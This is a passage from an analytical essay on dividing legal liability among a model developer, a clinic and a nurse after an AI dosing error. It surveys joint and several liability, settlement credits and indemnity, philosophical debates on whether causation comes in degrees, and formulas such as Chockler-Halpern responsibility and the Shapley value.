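Richard Wright took both sides of the braking case, but he has defended joint and several liability since at least *Allocating Liability Among Multiple Responsible Causes* (1988). His central claim is that a defendant who pays for the whole of an indivisible injury is paying for something it did cause.

Wright, Rothstein and other law professors' *Brief of Amici Curiae of American Law Professors in Support of Respondents* (2002), filed in a US Supreme Court case about railway workers' injuries, makes the fullest argument here for treating each party as fully responsible. If two careless people together cause an injury, it argues, calling either "50% responsible" makes as much sense as calling somebody 50 percent pregnant, because each was fully negligent and caused all of the injury. On this view, a court arrives at the 50 percent only by comparing them with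 each other, which it needs to do to divide the damages between them but not to decide what either owes the victim.

The brief tests several liability on a case where four people, acting separately, each put a drop of poison in somebody's coffee, and three drops are enough to kill. With only three poisoners, each would be a but-for cause of the death. Under several liability, adding a fourth cuts what each of the others owes from a third to a quarter, though they have done the same thing. A victim who cannot collect from everybody is then worse off because more people wronged them.

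Critics of joint and several liability usually start with a defendant who was barely at fault, and their standard example is *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987). Aloysia Wood was driving a small car on a Disney World ride when her fiancé's car hit hers from behind. The jury found the fiancé 85 percent at fault, Wood 14 percent and Disney 1 percent, but Disney had to pay 86 percent of the damages. The Florida Bar recounts that Florida's Supreme Court recognised that joint and several liability could be inequitable but left its abolition to the legislature. The legislature had already begun to restrict it.

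Wright's best answer is that the 99 percent is irrelevant. A defendant whose connection to the injury is too remote or trivial is not liable at all, and one who is liable can usually claim contribution from the others. Under joint liability, a defendant ends up paying more than its share only when the others can't or won't pay. The missing share must then fall on either a party who carelessly caused the injury or a victim who, in many cases, did nothing wrong. Several liability always puts it on the victim, who also has the trouble and expense of finding and suing every defendant.

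The critics' best answer is that joint and several liability is inconsistent with comparative fault. Tennessee's Supreme Court abandoned joint and several liability in *McIntyre v. Balentine* (1992), the same decision that adopted comparative fault, because it thought a system meant to tie liability to fault should not make defendants pay far more than their share of the fault. The American Tort Reform Association (2011), a coalition that represents businesses and other organisations, relied on this reasoning when it urged Pennsylvania to limit joint liability. The old rule developed when careless victims could not recover damages, so the plaintiffs who benefited from it were blameless. Aloysia Wood, however, was fourteen times as much at fault as Disney, and it is hard to see why Disney should have borne the whole risk that her fiancé would not pay.

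Another objection to joint and several liability is that it can raise the less culpable defendant's expected payment the most, even when every defendant is solvent. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) considers a victim with a $100 loss and two defendants, one 25 percent at fault and the other 75 percent. The victim has an even chance of winning against each, and the two results are independent. Under several liability, the first defendant expects to pay $12.50 on average and the second $37.50. Under joint and several liability, these averages rise by 150 percent to $31.25 and by about 17 percent to $43.75, because the victim will sometimes win against only one defendant and collect the full loss from it. Kornhauser and Revesz argue that the victim's higher average recovery brings payments closer to the harm the defendants caused if both are liable but this is hard to prove,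 but makes them pay too much if there is real doubt about their liability.

Wright has the better argument when the victim is blameless, as in the dosing example. The argument is weaker when the victim was also careless, but that is a reason to redistribute the unpaid share among everyone at fault, including the victim, rather than to adopt pure several liability. Suppose the patient, the developer, the clinic and the nurse have 20, 30, 30 and 20 percent of the fault, and the nurse again can't pay. The patient would recover $540,000 under several liability and $720,000 under joint and several liability. With redistribution, the patient bears a quarter of the nurse's $180,000 share and recovers $675,000. The American Law Institute called this the fairest way to handle insolvency, though it takes no official position on which rule states should adopt.

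### The American compromises

Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer count seven states with pure joint and several liability, fourteen with several liability and twenty-nine with a modified system between the two.

Many of the modified systems use a threshold. In New Jersey, only a defendant at least 60 percent at fault can be made to pay the other defendants' shares, according to the American Tort Reform Association's *Joint and Several Liability Reform*. With the clinic at 50 percent, the patient would get $720,000, just as under several liability. If jurors had put the clinic at 60 percent, it alone could have owed $900,000. The American Law Institute objects that thresholds work badly when there are many parties, because every defendant may fall below the line whatever it did. This could easily happen with a long AI supply chain.

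In California, defendants are instead jointly liable only for economic losses such as medical bills and lost pay, and each pays just its own share of losses such as pain and suffering. If $300,000 of the patient's loss were pain and suffering, the patient would lose the nurse's 20 percent of that sum and recover $840,000. An exception for defective products could matter for AI. According to White and Williams' *Joint and Several Liability* (2020), firms in the same chain of distribution may be jointly liable for all the harm such a product causes, although California's courts disagree about this.

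These labels can also mislead. Michigan is on the list of several-liability states, but the statute reproduced in Michigan Legal Center's *MCL § 600.6304* makes an exception for some malpractice cases. If a case includes a malpractice claim against a health provider covered by the rule and the patient is blameless, every defendant is jointly liable, including those that are not health providers. If the clinic is covered, the patient in the dosing example could collect the full $900,000 from the software company. If the patient had been partly at fault, the court could have redistributed the nurse's share on a motion made within six months of the final judgment.

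### Parties who have settled or are absent

When one defendant settles, the court can reduce what the others owe by either the amount of the settlement or the settling party's share of the fault. Suppose the clinic settles before trial, the jury later assigns it 50 percent of the fault, and the developer is jointly liable for whatever the patient can still claim. The developer would then owe the total damages minus the settlement under the first method, or half the damages under the second.

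| Clinic settles for | Method | Developer owes | Patient receives in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | Subtract the dollars paid | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| $300,000 | Subtract the clinic's share | $450,000 | $750,000 |
| $600,000 | Subtract the dollars paid | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| $600,000 | Subtract the clinic's share | $450,000 | $1,050,000 |

Under the first method, the developer pays more if the patient settled for too little and less if the patient settled for a high amount. Under the second, the patient bears the loss from a bad settlement and keeps the gain from a good one. The U.S. Supreme Court chose the second method for maritime cases in *McDermott, Inc. v. AmClyde* (1994), reasoning that a defendant who goes to trial should ordinarily pay its proportionate share. The Court accepted that a victim might sometimes collect more than the loss.

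How the court credits a settlement affects whether cases settle. If it subtracts the dollar amount from the judgment, each settlement reduces what the remaining defendant could owe, and the victim gets nothing in return for that benefit. Kornhauser and Revesz show that under this rule, joint and several liability can discourage settlement when the victim's chances against each defendant are independent, but can encourage it when the victim will either win against both defendants or lose to both.

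A different problem arises when someone who shares the fault is not part of the lawsuit. In *Fabre v. Marin* (1993), a woman injured in a car that her husband was driving sued the owner and driver of another car, but not her husband. According to a Florida Senate report (2008), Florida's Supreme Court read the word "party" in the state's statute to include people outside the lawsuit, so the defendants did not have to pay for the husband's share of the fault.

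This gives defendants a strong reason to blame whoever is missing. Suppose the developer in the dosing example has gone bankrupt and the clinic is the only party able to pay. Under several liability, the clinic owes $450,000 if jurors leave its share of fault at 50 percent. If its lawyers persuade them to shift 20 percentage points to the developer, which may have nobody in court to respond, the clinic owes $270,000, and that is all the patient gets. Under full joint and several liability, the clinic would gain nothing by shifting blame, because it would owe $900,000 either way.

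Blaming someone who has settled works in much the same way. McGee had already settled when Tesla's lawyer told the jury that "the cause is he dropped his cellphone", as Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025) reports. Each percentage point of fault that jurors assigned to McGee instead of Tesla reduced what Tesla owed without increasing what McGee paid.

Florida has some protection against abuse. Defendants must plead an absent party's fault and identify that party if they can. They must also prove the fault at trial, according to HPY Law's *Who Goes on the Verdict Form* (2016). The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model statute from 1977, instead leaves absent people out. A comment to the Act, quoted in the Alaska Supreme Court's *Universal Motors, Inc. v. Neary* (1999), explains that a court cannot be certain whether such a person was at fault or will ever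 be sued, and that its findings would not bind that person. But if absent people are left out under several liability, the defendants in court divide 100 percent of the fault among themselves even if somebody else was mostly to blame. South Carolina recently moved towards Florida's position by letting defendants put absent parties on the verdict form, according to Cozen O'Connor's *South Carolina's New Tort Reform and Liquor Liability Law*.

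### What indemnity clauses change

Firms often agree in advance who will bear the final cost. An indemnity clause is a promise by one party to cover another's liability. Suppose the clinic's contract requires it to indemnify the developer against all patients' claims. The patient never agreed to this, so it does not reduce what the developer owes the patient. Under joint and several liability, the patient can still collect $900,000 from the developer, which can then recover that amount from the clinic. The 1978 Act preserves such clauses, and they override the division a court would otherwise make. The clinic would therefore pay the full $900,000, even though it was only half at fault.

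A promise to indemnify is worth only what the party who made it can pay. If the clinic is bankrupt, the developer has paid $900,000 and has a worthless contract. An indemnity clause can also help the victim indirectly. If the clinic had agreed to indemnify the nurse, the patient might be able to collect the nurse's $180,000, which would matter a great deal in a state with several liability.

Victims who signed a contract themselves are in a weaker position, and many businesses that suffer losses from AI will have accepted their supplier's terms. McDermott, for example, had bought a crane from AmClyde, and its hook broke while the crane was lifting an oil platform. The jury put the loss at $2.1 million and assigned 32 percent of the responsibility to AmClyde, but the sales contract barred McDermott from recovering that $672,000. The U.S. Supreme Court (1994) declined to shift AmClyde's share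 to the hook's maker, which owed only its own 38 percent, or $798,000.

Under English law, the cost of a liability cap that a customer accepted can instead fall on another liable firm. If a customer has validly agreed to cap a developer's liability at $100,000, another firm that is liable for the same loss may still have to pay the customer in full. Under the 1978 Act, that firm can then recover no more than $100,000 from the developer.

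## Whether one cause can be more of a cause than another

Several liability and contribution both start from each party's percentage of responsibility, and people often assume that this percentage measures how much the party caused. If it did, jurors who gave the clinic 30 percent would be estimating a quantity, and their estimate could be right or wrong. This reading assumes that one cause of an injury can be more of a cause than another, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes sense.

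### Causes that add and causes that interact

Some causes have separate shares of an effect. In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010, first published in 1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question has an answer in classical physics because each force has its own law. Newton's law gives the gravitational force, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force, and the two forces add. Suppose gravity alone would accelerate the particle at 6 metres per second squared, and electricity alone at 4 in the same direction. Together they produce 10, so gravity accounts for 60 percent. Neither force changes the other's effect, so the shares are the same whichever force a physicist calculates first.

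Even when forces add, we can sensibly divide their effect into percentages only if they push in the same direction. If electricity's contribution of 4 opposed gravity's 6, the particle would accelerate by 2, and gravity's share of that acceleration would be 300 percent.

The dosing example has a different structure. To keep the arithmetic simple, imagine a clinic with one safeguard that either catches the model's errors or doesn't.

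| | Safeguard works | Safeguard fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model converts correctly | $0 | $0 |
| Model makes an error | $0 | $900,000 |

The model's error and the safeguard's failure cause harm only together. If we start with everything working and add the error first, it adds no harm, and the safeguard's failure then adds $900,000. In the opposite order, the error adds the whole $900,000. We can use Coulomb's law to calculate the electric force on an object whether or not gravity also acts on it, but we can't calculate a similar figure for the error, because its contribution depends on whether the safeguard works. One could average the two orders, as the Shapley value does, but that is a decision about how to divide a joint effect.

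Two causes can also interact to produce only part of the harm. Suppose a working safeguard would have caught the error late, after $100,000 of harm. The error alone then accounts for that $100,000. The other $800,000 required both the error and the safeguard's failure, and knowing more about either one separately does not help to divide it.

### Shares that add to more than 100 percent

Epidemiologists often deal with interacting causes. One of their measures, the attributable fraction, is the proportion of cases among exposed people that would not have happened without the exposure. They calculate it by subtracting the disease rate without the exposure from the rate with the exposure, then dividing the result by the rate with the exposure.

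Asbestos and smoking are the standard example, because workers exposed to both get lung cancer far more often than one would expect from the two separate risks. The figures here are invented but follow that pattern.

| Lung cancer deaths a year per 100,000 workers | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 10 | 50 |
| Smokers | 100 | 500 |

Among smokers exposed to asbestos, 500 in every 100,000 die each year. Without smoking, there would be 50 deaths, so the fraction attributable to smoking is 450/500, or 90 percent. Without asbestos, there would be 100, so the fraction attributable to asbestos is 400/500, or 80 percent. The two fractions add up to 170 percent.

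This is because some deaths count twice. Of the 500 deaths, 10 would happen without either exposure, smoking adds 90 by itself, and asbestos adds 40 by itself. The remaining 360 occur only when workers have both exposures. Removing either exposure would prevent those 360, so they belong in both fractions.

Both fractions are correct and useful for prevention. An employer that removed the asbestos would prevent 400 deaths, and a campaign that stopped all the smoking would prevent 450. Using the fractions to divide a bill is a problem. If the employer is responsible only for the deaths that asbestos adds by itself, its share is 8 percent. If it is also responsible for all 360 joint deaths, its share is 80 percent. Splitting the joint deaths equally gives 44 percent. The death rates are the same in each case, so they give no reason to prefer one share over another.

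In the variant of the dosing example, where either safeguard would have stopped the dose, each of the three lapses has an attributable fraction of 100 percent, which is why the total came to three times the loss. In the original case, by contrast, the clinic's lapse and the nurse's each have a fraction of zero, although correcting both would have prevented the whole injury.

Attributable fractions also describe groups. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (2025), Baron, Beebee and colleagues find it plausible that smoking can be a stronger cause of a disease than obesity across a population, but they deny that causes of a single event differ in strength. For one worker who smoked and was exposed to asbestos, the 80 percent is at best the chance that the worker would have escaped cancer without the asbestos, not the share of the cancer that asbestos caused.

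### Sartorio's argument

Carolina Sartorio (2020), in *More of a Cause?*, argues that degrees of causation are an illusion. Sartorio was writing about the ethics of war, where some philosophers hold that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to an unjust war. Sartorio's summary, *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, sets out an argument with two premises:

1. If causal contributions came in degrees, there would be several equally plausible standards for measuring them.
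2. Those standards sometimes give conflicting answers, and there is no principled way to choose between them, which is unacceptable.
3. Therefore, causal contributions do not come in degrees.

Sartorio concentrates on two standards for comparing causes, sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is how close a cause comes to being enough for the effect. Necessity is how close it comes to being required for the effect. The two standards can conflict, as in a dish made with a lot of black beans and a little cilantro. The cook could have used any other beans, but no other herb would give the dish the right taste. The beans therefore contribute more by sufficiency, and the cilantro more by necessity. Sartorio thinks it makes no sense to ask which contributes more overall.

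Sartorio also uses two shootings that sharpen the conflict. In the first, a bird slows your bullet and dislodges a boulder. The slowed bullet and the boulder together kill the victim, but neither would have been enough alone. In the second, you are one of many people who shoot the victim at the same moment, and any one bullet would have killed the victim. Your shot was necessary but not sufficient in the first case, and sufficient but not necessary in the second. Sartorio considers in which case the shooter is more of a cause and is "at a loss about what to say".

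The standards also rank the parties differently in the original dosing example. The developer ranks first by necessity, because the model's error was the only but-for cause. All three parties tie on a simple count of sufficiency, because the error needed one other lapse to cause the injury and each of the other lapses needed only the error. A court that divided the loss by necessity might charge the developer $900,000, while one that used this count of sufficiency might charge each party $300,000.

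The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Someone could object that the purpose of a comparison determines which standard to use. For example, a safety engineer who can fix only one thing should care about necessity. But the usefulness of that standard to the engineer doesn't make the developer more of a cause.

A better reply is that conflicting standards may leave some comparisons unanswered without ruling out the rest. There may be no answer to whether a sprinter or a marathon runner is fitter, but both are fitter than somebody who gets out of breath on the stairs. Similarly, one cause might be greater than another by every reasonable standard. This would make Sartorio's conclusion too strong, but it would not help a court much. The court would still not know how to treat parties whose contributions can't be compared, and even a complete ranking would not give it percentages.

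### Demirtas and Kaiserman on degrees

Huzeyfe Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, replies that philosophical theories often conflict without anyone concluding that their subject is an illusion. Utilitarians and followers of Kant disagree about which acts are right, but few people infer that no act is right. Sartorio told Demirtas that the argument is slightly different: conflicting standards create a puzzle, and the best solution is to explain away the appearance of degrees. Demirtas considers this premature, partly because philosophers paid little attention to degrees of causation until recently.

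Demirtas argues that people can hardly do without degrees of causation. Historians ask whether nationalism was more of a cause of the First World War than militarism, and doctors ask which medicine did more to cure a patient. The answers affect what people do. If bad roads cause more accidents than bad driving, it makes sense to repair the roads first. Demirtas also argues that contributions can differ in degree even when all of them are necessary. Suppose a tank needs ten gallons of water, Suzy pours in seven and Timmy pours in three, and nobody else has any. The tank would not be full without both of them, but it seems natural to say that Suzy contributed more.

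This is true of the water, because gallons can be added together. It is less clearly true of filling the tank, since Timmy's three gallons were as necessary as Suzy's seven. The case of the two companies whose oil burned down the barn raises the same problem. Demirtas acknowledges that it is difficult to talk about portions of a death, and suggests that a more sophisticated account may solve the problem. Until one does, the examples show only that causes can have shares when the effect divides into parts, and those are the cases where courts need the least help.

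Alex Kaiserman takes a position between Sartorio and Demirtas. As Baron and colleagues explain it, Kaiserman thinks that several events cause an effect together, in one joint causing. Each event either is or isn't one of the causes, and none is more of a cause than another, but events can contribute to the joint causing to different degrees. If Bob and Alice surround a tree together, it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did, since neither surrounded it alone, but she may have contributed more to surrounding it.

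In *Partial Liability*, Kaiserman (2017) argues from this that defendants should be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss, because the purpose of this area of law is to correct wrongs. In most cases, the law now holds a defendant liable for the whole of a loss or for none of it. Kaiserman's proposal resembles several liability, except that each defendant's percentage would depend on causal contribution rather than on a judgment about fault. It also directly challenges Wright's claim that someone who pays for an indivisible injury is paying for something they caused.

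Kaiserman's theory requires a way to measure contributions. Alice's contribution might be the part of the circle around the tree that she covers, but the dosing injury has nothing like that circle. Kaiserman's measure is based on sufficiency. Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, recognise a difficulty with this measure, which is that the size of a person's contribution can depend on circumstances that have nothing to do with what the person did. The nurse's inattention comes closer to being sufficient for an injury if the model makes errors often. If an update made the model's errors a hundred times more common, the nurse's inattention would be roughly a hundred times more likely to lead to an injury, though the nurse had not changed. It would be strange if that alone made the nurse owe more.

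### Can several measures be combined?

No single measure seems right, and Baron and colleagues argue that a court would not get degrees of causation by combining several either. They use the writing of their own paper as an example. Suppose one author had the idea that made the paper possible but did little work, another spent the most hours on routine tasks such as the bibliography, and a third wrote most of the words. Each fact matters for something, such as how grateful the others should be or who should do the revisions, but identifying who did the most "causing" adds nothing to these facts.

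Their more formal argument uses a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. Suppose three standards rank the parties in the dosing example like this:

| Standard | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Developer | Clinic | Nurse |
| Closeness in time | Nurse | Developer | Clinic |
| Sufficiency | Clinic | Nurse | Developer |

These hypothetical rankings show what can go wrong. Two of the three standards put the developer above the clinic, two put the clinic above the nurse, and two put the nurse above the developer. A majority vote among the standards therefore produces a cycle with no winner.

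Arrow showed that this problem extends beyond majority voting. When there are three or more things to rank, no method of combining rankings can always produce a complete and consistent order while meeting four conditions. The method must work for every pattern of rankings, it must put one thing above another when all the rankings do, its comparison of two things must not depend on where a third stands, and it must not copy one ranking every time. Baron and colleagues think that any overall measure of causation should meet these conditions, and conclude that no such measure exists.

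The theorem applies to rankings, so a court could avoid it by giving each standard a score on a common scale and taking a weighted average. But someone would have to choose the scale and the weights, and the facts of the accident don't determine them. The American Law Institute lists two factors without weighting them, so someone would have to make the same choices there.

The theorem might equally rule out overall responsibility. Baron and colleagues reply that people don't usually combine legal, moral and other kinds of responsibility into one. But courts do combine different considerations within legal responsibility, and have to reach a single figure. This practice is defensible because jurors are deciding how much each party should bear. They can choose weights as part of that decision, whereas a scientist who chose weights to suit the case would not be measuring anything.

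### Why people still think in degrees

Phyllis Illari, David Lagnado and Samantha Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, object that this debate relies too much on simple examples. ("Token" causes are causes of a single event, such as one crash.) They point to many experiments in which people rate causes on a scale and their ratings vary systematically. In one set of studies, somebody rolls a six, tosses heads and wins a prize. People rate the six as more of a cause when the prize requires both, because the six was less likely, but they rate the heads higher when either would have been enough.

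Baron and colleagues suspect that a middling rating often means that people are unsure whether something was a cause. But Illari and colleagues report experiments in which people were completely confident that something was a weak cause. They also argue that degrees of causation are useful even if there is no uniquely correct way to measure them. Someone with diabetes whose blood sugar drops too low may have dozens of causes to consider, including breakfast, an insulin dose and the previous day's exercise. Knowing which made the most difference helps the person prevent another drop.

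These experiments suggest how jurors may choose percentages. If the pattern for dice and coins carries over to accidents, jurors in the variant of the dosing example would see a rare model error as more of a cause than a nurse's everyday inattention, because the injury needed both. At the original clinic, where either safeguard lapse was enough, they would give more weight to whichever lapse was more common. This reasoning would be consistent, but it could still divide the $900,000 unfairly. Illari and colleagues agree with Sartorio and Baron's group that degrees of causation cannot settle degrees of moral responsibility.

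### Does blame follow causal share?

Sara Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, shows why it is hard to divide responsibility by how much each party causally contributed. She compares two cases in which two assassins, unaware of each other, shoot the same victim, who dies. In the first, either bullet would have been enough to kill. In the second, the victim is unusually hardy and dies only because both bullets hit. Bernstein asks whether each assassin's share of moral responsibility differs between the two cases.

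One possible answer is that the assassins are equally responsible in both cases, because they intended and did the same things. Bernstein rejects this answer in favour of a principle called Proportionality, under which people are morally responsible for an outcome in proportion to how much they contributed to it. But which assassins contributed more depends on what causing is. If causing means producing an effect, the assassins contributed more when one bullet was enough, because each fully produced the death, whereas each produced only part of it when the victim was hardy. If causing means being something the effect depended on, the assassins of the hardy victim contributed more, because either could have saved the victim by not shooting.

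The nurse is in the same position. Once the model had made its error, the nurse's lapse was enough for the injury at the original clinic, while in the variant it was necessary. The nurse may not know which kind of clinic it is. If Proportionality is true, the nurse's share of the blame depends on the design of an alarm system somebody else chose. Bernstein accepts this kind of consequence and calls it "proportionality luck".

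Bernstein also finds that the leading theories of causation measure the wrong thing. Some philosophers hold that causes transfer energy to their effects. But if two soldiers must each press a button to launch a weapon, a soldier who dances on the button transfers more energy than one who presses it with a finger, yet is no more responsible. The theory is even less useful for omissions, such as those of the clinic and the nurse, because someone who fails to act transfers no energy. The but-for test handles many omissions but gives only a yes-or-no answer.

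Demirtas defends degrees of causation but thinks Proportionality is false. *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI* (Demirtas 2023) tests Proportionality with six possible measures of causal share and gives a counterexample for each, comparing wrongdoers who have the same intentions and knowledge.

| Measure | Case | What Proportionality implies |
|---|---|---|
| Energy transferred | Killing one victim takes 10 units of energy and killing another takes 20 | Murdering a frail person is less blameworthy than murdering a strong one |
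| Proportion of the energy needed | Two murderers push a victim off a cliff, one twice as hard as the other | The one who pushed harder is much more to blame |
| Portion of the outcome | Two people prepare material for a defamatory video, and an arbitrary edit keeps more of one person's work | The person whose work survived the edit is more to blame |
| How hard the person is to replace | Only one gang member can plan the kidnapping of a well-guarded victim, but many could plan that of an ordinary person | Kidnapping an unprotected person is less blameworthy |
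| Influence on how and when it happens | Two people must press buttons to kill a victim, but only one button affects the time and manner of death | The person with that button is more to blame |
| Increase in probability | A murderer kills one victim with a poison that works 65 percent of the time and another with one that works 95 percent of the time | The murderer is less to blame for the first death |

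None of these results is believable. Demirtas suggests that when people who contribute more seem to deserve more praise or blame, the explanation is usually what they knew, intended or cared about. If Suzy makes a friend's birthday cake and Billy only adds the cherries, Suzy seems to deserve more praise, but probably because she cared more. If Billy had worked just as hard but a demon had kept undoing his work until only the cherries were left, he and Suzy would deserve equal praise. Talbert (2024), in *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes*, similarly concludes from Sartorio's and Bernstein's cases that blameworthiness does not depend on what a person's conduct causes.

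Most of Demirtas's counterexamples involve people who deliberately do serious wrong, so they are less decisive about cases of carelessness. Demirtas also takes no position on legal responsibility, and accepts that people may owe compensation when an AI system causes harm even if nobody is morally responsible for what it did. This view fits the law better than Proportionality does. Causation helps determine who may have to pay, and can do so without determining how much blame each of them deserves.

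### Which legal percentages survive

Even if causation has no degrees, courts can still use percentages when they are measuring something else that does. Baron and colleagues give the example of two company directors whose negligence leads to a bankruptcy. If one director's decisions lost $1 million and the other's lost $100,000, a court can divide the losses ten to one by counting the dollars each director lost, without finding that one was ten times as much of a cause of the bankruptcy. Percentages for divisible harm are therefore unaffected, including the 70 to 30 split between the two companies whose oil made a stream unusable.

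Comparisons of fault also remain possible, because carelessness comes in degrees. Baron and colleagues change the example so that the director who lost $1 million made an ordinary mistake and the one who lost $100,000 was grossly negligent. A court that weighs negligence can then assign the larger share to the director who lost less. Tennessee's Supreme Court abandoned joint and several liability to tie payment to fault, and its argument did not depend on degrees of causation.

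German courts' comparison of how likely each side's conduct made the harm also doesn't require causation to have degrees, since probabilities have degrees either way. The same is true of most of the factors that the American Law Institute includes in "the strength of the causal connection", such as remoteness and likelihood. The phrase misleads jurors only if they think these factors add up to an amount of causing. Baron and colleagues recommend "cutting out the middleman", which here would mean asking jurors about each factor directly.

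However, a court cannot divide an indivisible injury by how much each party caused. This undermines both the comparison of causal contributions in *Murray v. Fairbanks Morse* and Kaiserman's case for partial liability. It does not affect Pennsylvania's equal division among strictly liable defendants, because a court can divide a loss equally without claiming that the defendants contributed equally.

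Several liability loses one of the arguments for it. The clinic's lawyer could not argue that the silent alarm caused only $270,000 of the patient's injury, but could still argue that the clinic should pay only 30 percent because the developer and the nurse behaved worse.

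## Formulas that give each party a number

On the same evidence, one jury can assign the clinic 30 percent of the fault and another 50 percent, and neither has to explain why. A formula would give every court the same answer on the same facts. Even if an injury has no true causal shares for a formula to measure, courts might value that consistency, as English judges did when they adopted standard reductions in damages for not wearing a seat belt.

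The two best-known formulas are the degree of responsibility, from computer science, and the Shapley value, from game theory. Both depend on what would have happened if people had behaved differently, so using either requires a precise way to state that.

### Causal models

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that show how some of them depend on others. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) introduces the idea with a forest fire. One variable is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it doesn't, another is 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and a third is 1 if the forest burns. If either the lightning or the match is enough to start a fire, the fire variable equals the larger of the other two. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, the fire variable equals the smaller.

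The dosing example needs four variables. M is 1 if the model makes its error, A is 1 if the alarm is off, N is 1 if the nurse is inattentive, and H is 1 if the patient suffers the injury. The two versions of the example are then:

original: H = min(M, max(A, N))

variant: H = min(M, A, N)

The equations work in one direction, like instructions in a computer program. To find out what would have happened with the alarm on, we set A to 0, regardless of why the clinic switched it off, and recalculate H. Changing H doesn't change A. If a pharmacist had intercepted the dose, the patient would have been safe, but the alarm would still have been off.

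Whoever builds the model also chooses the variables, and only things with variables can count as causes. Halpern points out that if a model of a patient's lung cancer has no variable for smoking, smoking can never count as a cause. Likewise, the model above can't be used to blame a hospital inspector who never checked the alarm, because none of its four variables represents what the inspector did.

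### Degree of responsibility

Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation that is more permissive than the but-for test. Roughly, an act is a cause if the harm would have depended on it after some change in the other circumstances, though the definition restricts which changes are allowed. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a score by counting the changes. If k is the smallest number of other changes that would make a party's act decisive, the party's degree of responsibility is:

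1 / (1 + k)

An act that was not a cause scores 0.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, no single vote is decisive. Five other people would have to switch sides, making the result 6–5, before any one supporter's vote mattered. Each supporter's degree of responsibility for the victory is therefore 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six supporters is decisive and scores 1, and the five who voted for the loser score 0.

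In the original dosing example, the developer scores 1 because the injury depended on the model's error without any other change. The clinic scores 1/2 because its lapse becomes decisive after one change. If the nurse had been attentive, the injury would have depended on the alarm. The nurse also scores 1/2, because the nurse's inattention would have been decisive if the alarm had been on. In the variant, each lapse was decisive without any change, so all three parties score 1.

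This improves on the but-for test, which gives the clinic and the nurse no responsibility in the original case. But the scores total 2 in the original case and 3 in the variant, so they are not shares of a loss. A court could rescale the original scores to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which would make the developer pay $450,000 and the others $225,000 each. Chockler and Halpern do not propose this, and they have doubts about using the scores to set payments at all. They imagine two children whose rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment. If either rock would have broken the bottle, each child scores 1/2, and they ask whether each should pay $50. If breaking the bottle took both rocks, each child scores 1, so charging them by score would collect $200.

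Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the score. That name would suit its use in engineering, where a component that scores 1 for a system's success is a single point of failure, and a low score means the system has backups.

The score also ignores how many ways an act could become decisive. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025), which concerns models of software, argues that one small combination of changes can outweigh hundreds of only slightly larger ones. Chockler and Halpern notice a related problem in voting, where the only voter in a 1–0 election and each of the hundred winning voters in a 100–99 election all score 1, though the hundred could fairly say that they shared the responsibility.

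### Degree of blame

A person's degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern add a second score, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. To calculate it, they multiply the person's degree of responsibility in each situation the person considered possible by the probability of that situation, then add the results.

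Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One has a live bullet and the other nine have blanks, but none of them knows who has the live bullet. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each thinks the live bullet is equally likely to be in any of the rifles, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who was wrongly certain of having a blank could be fully responsible but have a degree of blame of 0.

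A court need not calculate blame from what a person actually believed. If a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, the doctor's blame is 0 based on those beliefs. It is much higher based on what the doctor would have believed after reading the medical literature and taking the patient's blood pressure. Chockler and Halpern leave the choice between these two sets of beliefs to the law.

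The score gives a nurse less blame for knowing that the alarm is off. Suppose one recommended dose in 1,000 is wrong. A nurse who believes the alarm is on should expect inattention to be decisive whenever a dose is wrong, so the nurse's degree of blame is 1/1,000. A nurse who knows the alarm is off has a degree of responsibility of only 1/2 when an error occurs, so the degree of blame falls to 1/2,000. The lower score makes some sense because reading the dose would have been useless, but many people would think worse of the second nurse, who knew that a safeguard was missing and carried on. The model has no variable for reporting the silent alarm, so the score leaves out the nurse's failure to report it.

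Chockler and Halpern also calculate blame after the event. In their example, a farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent, and a cold costs $300. If the neighbour catches a cold, there is a one in three chance that it would not have happened without the spraying, which suggests damages of $100. This one-third is what epidemiologists call the attributable fraction. When several causes interact, their attributable fractions can again add up to more than 1.

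### The Shapley value

The Shapley value avoids this problem because its shares always add up to the total. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide what a group gains or owes together. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply it to damages. For each possible group of parties S, they define v(S) as the harm that would have occurred if only the parties in S had committed their lapses.

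If the lapses are added one at a time, each party is assigned the extra harm that appears when its lapse is added. That amount depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over every order. The original dosing example has three parties and therefore six orders.

| Order in which the lapses are added | Whose lapse completes the harm |
|---|---|
| Developer, clinic, nurse | Clinic |
| Developer, nurse, clinic | Nurse |
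| Clinic, developer, nurse | Developer |
| Clinic, nurse, developer | Developer |
| Nurse, developer, clinic | Developer |
| Nurse, clinic, developer | Developer |

The developer completes the harm in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3, or $600,000. The clinic and the nurse each complete it in one order, so each has a share of 1/6, or $150,000.

The general formula reaches the same result without listing the orders. With n parties, party i's share is the sum, over every group S that does not include i, of:

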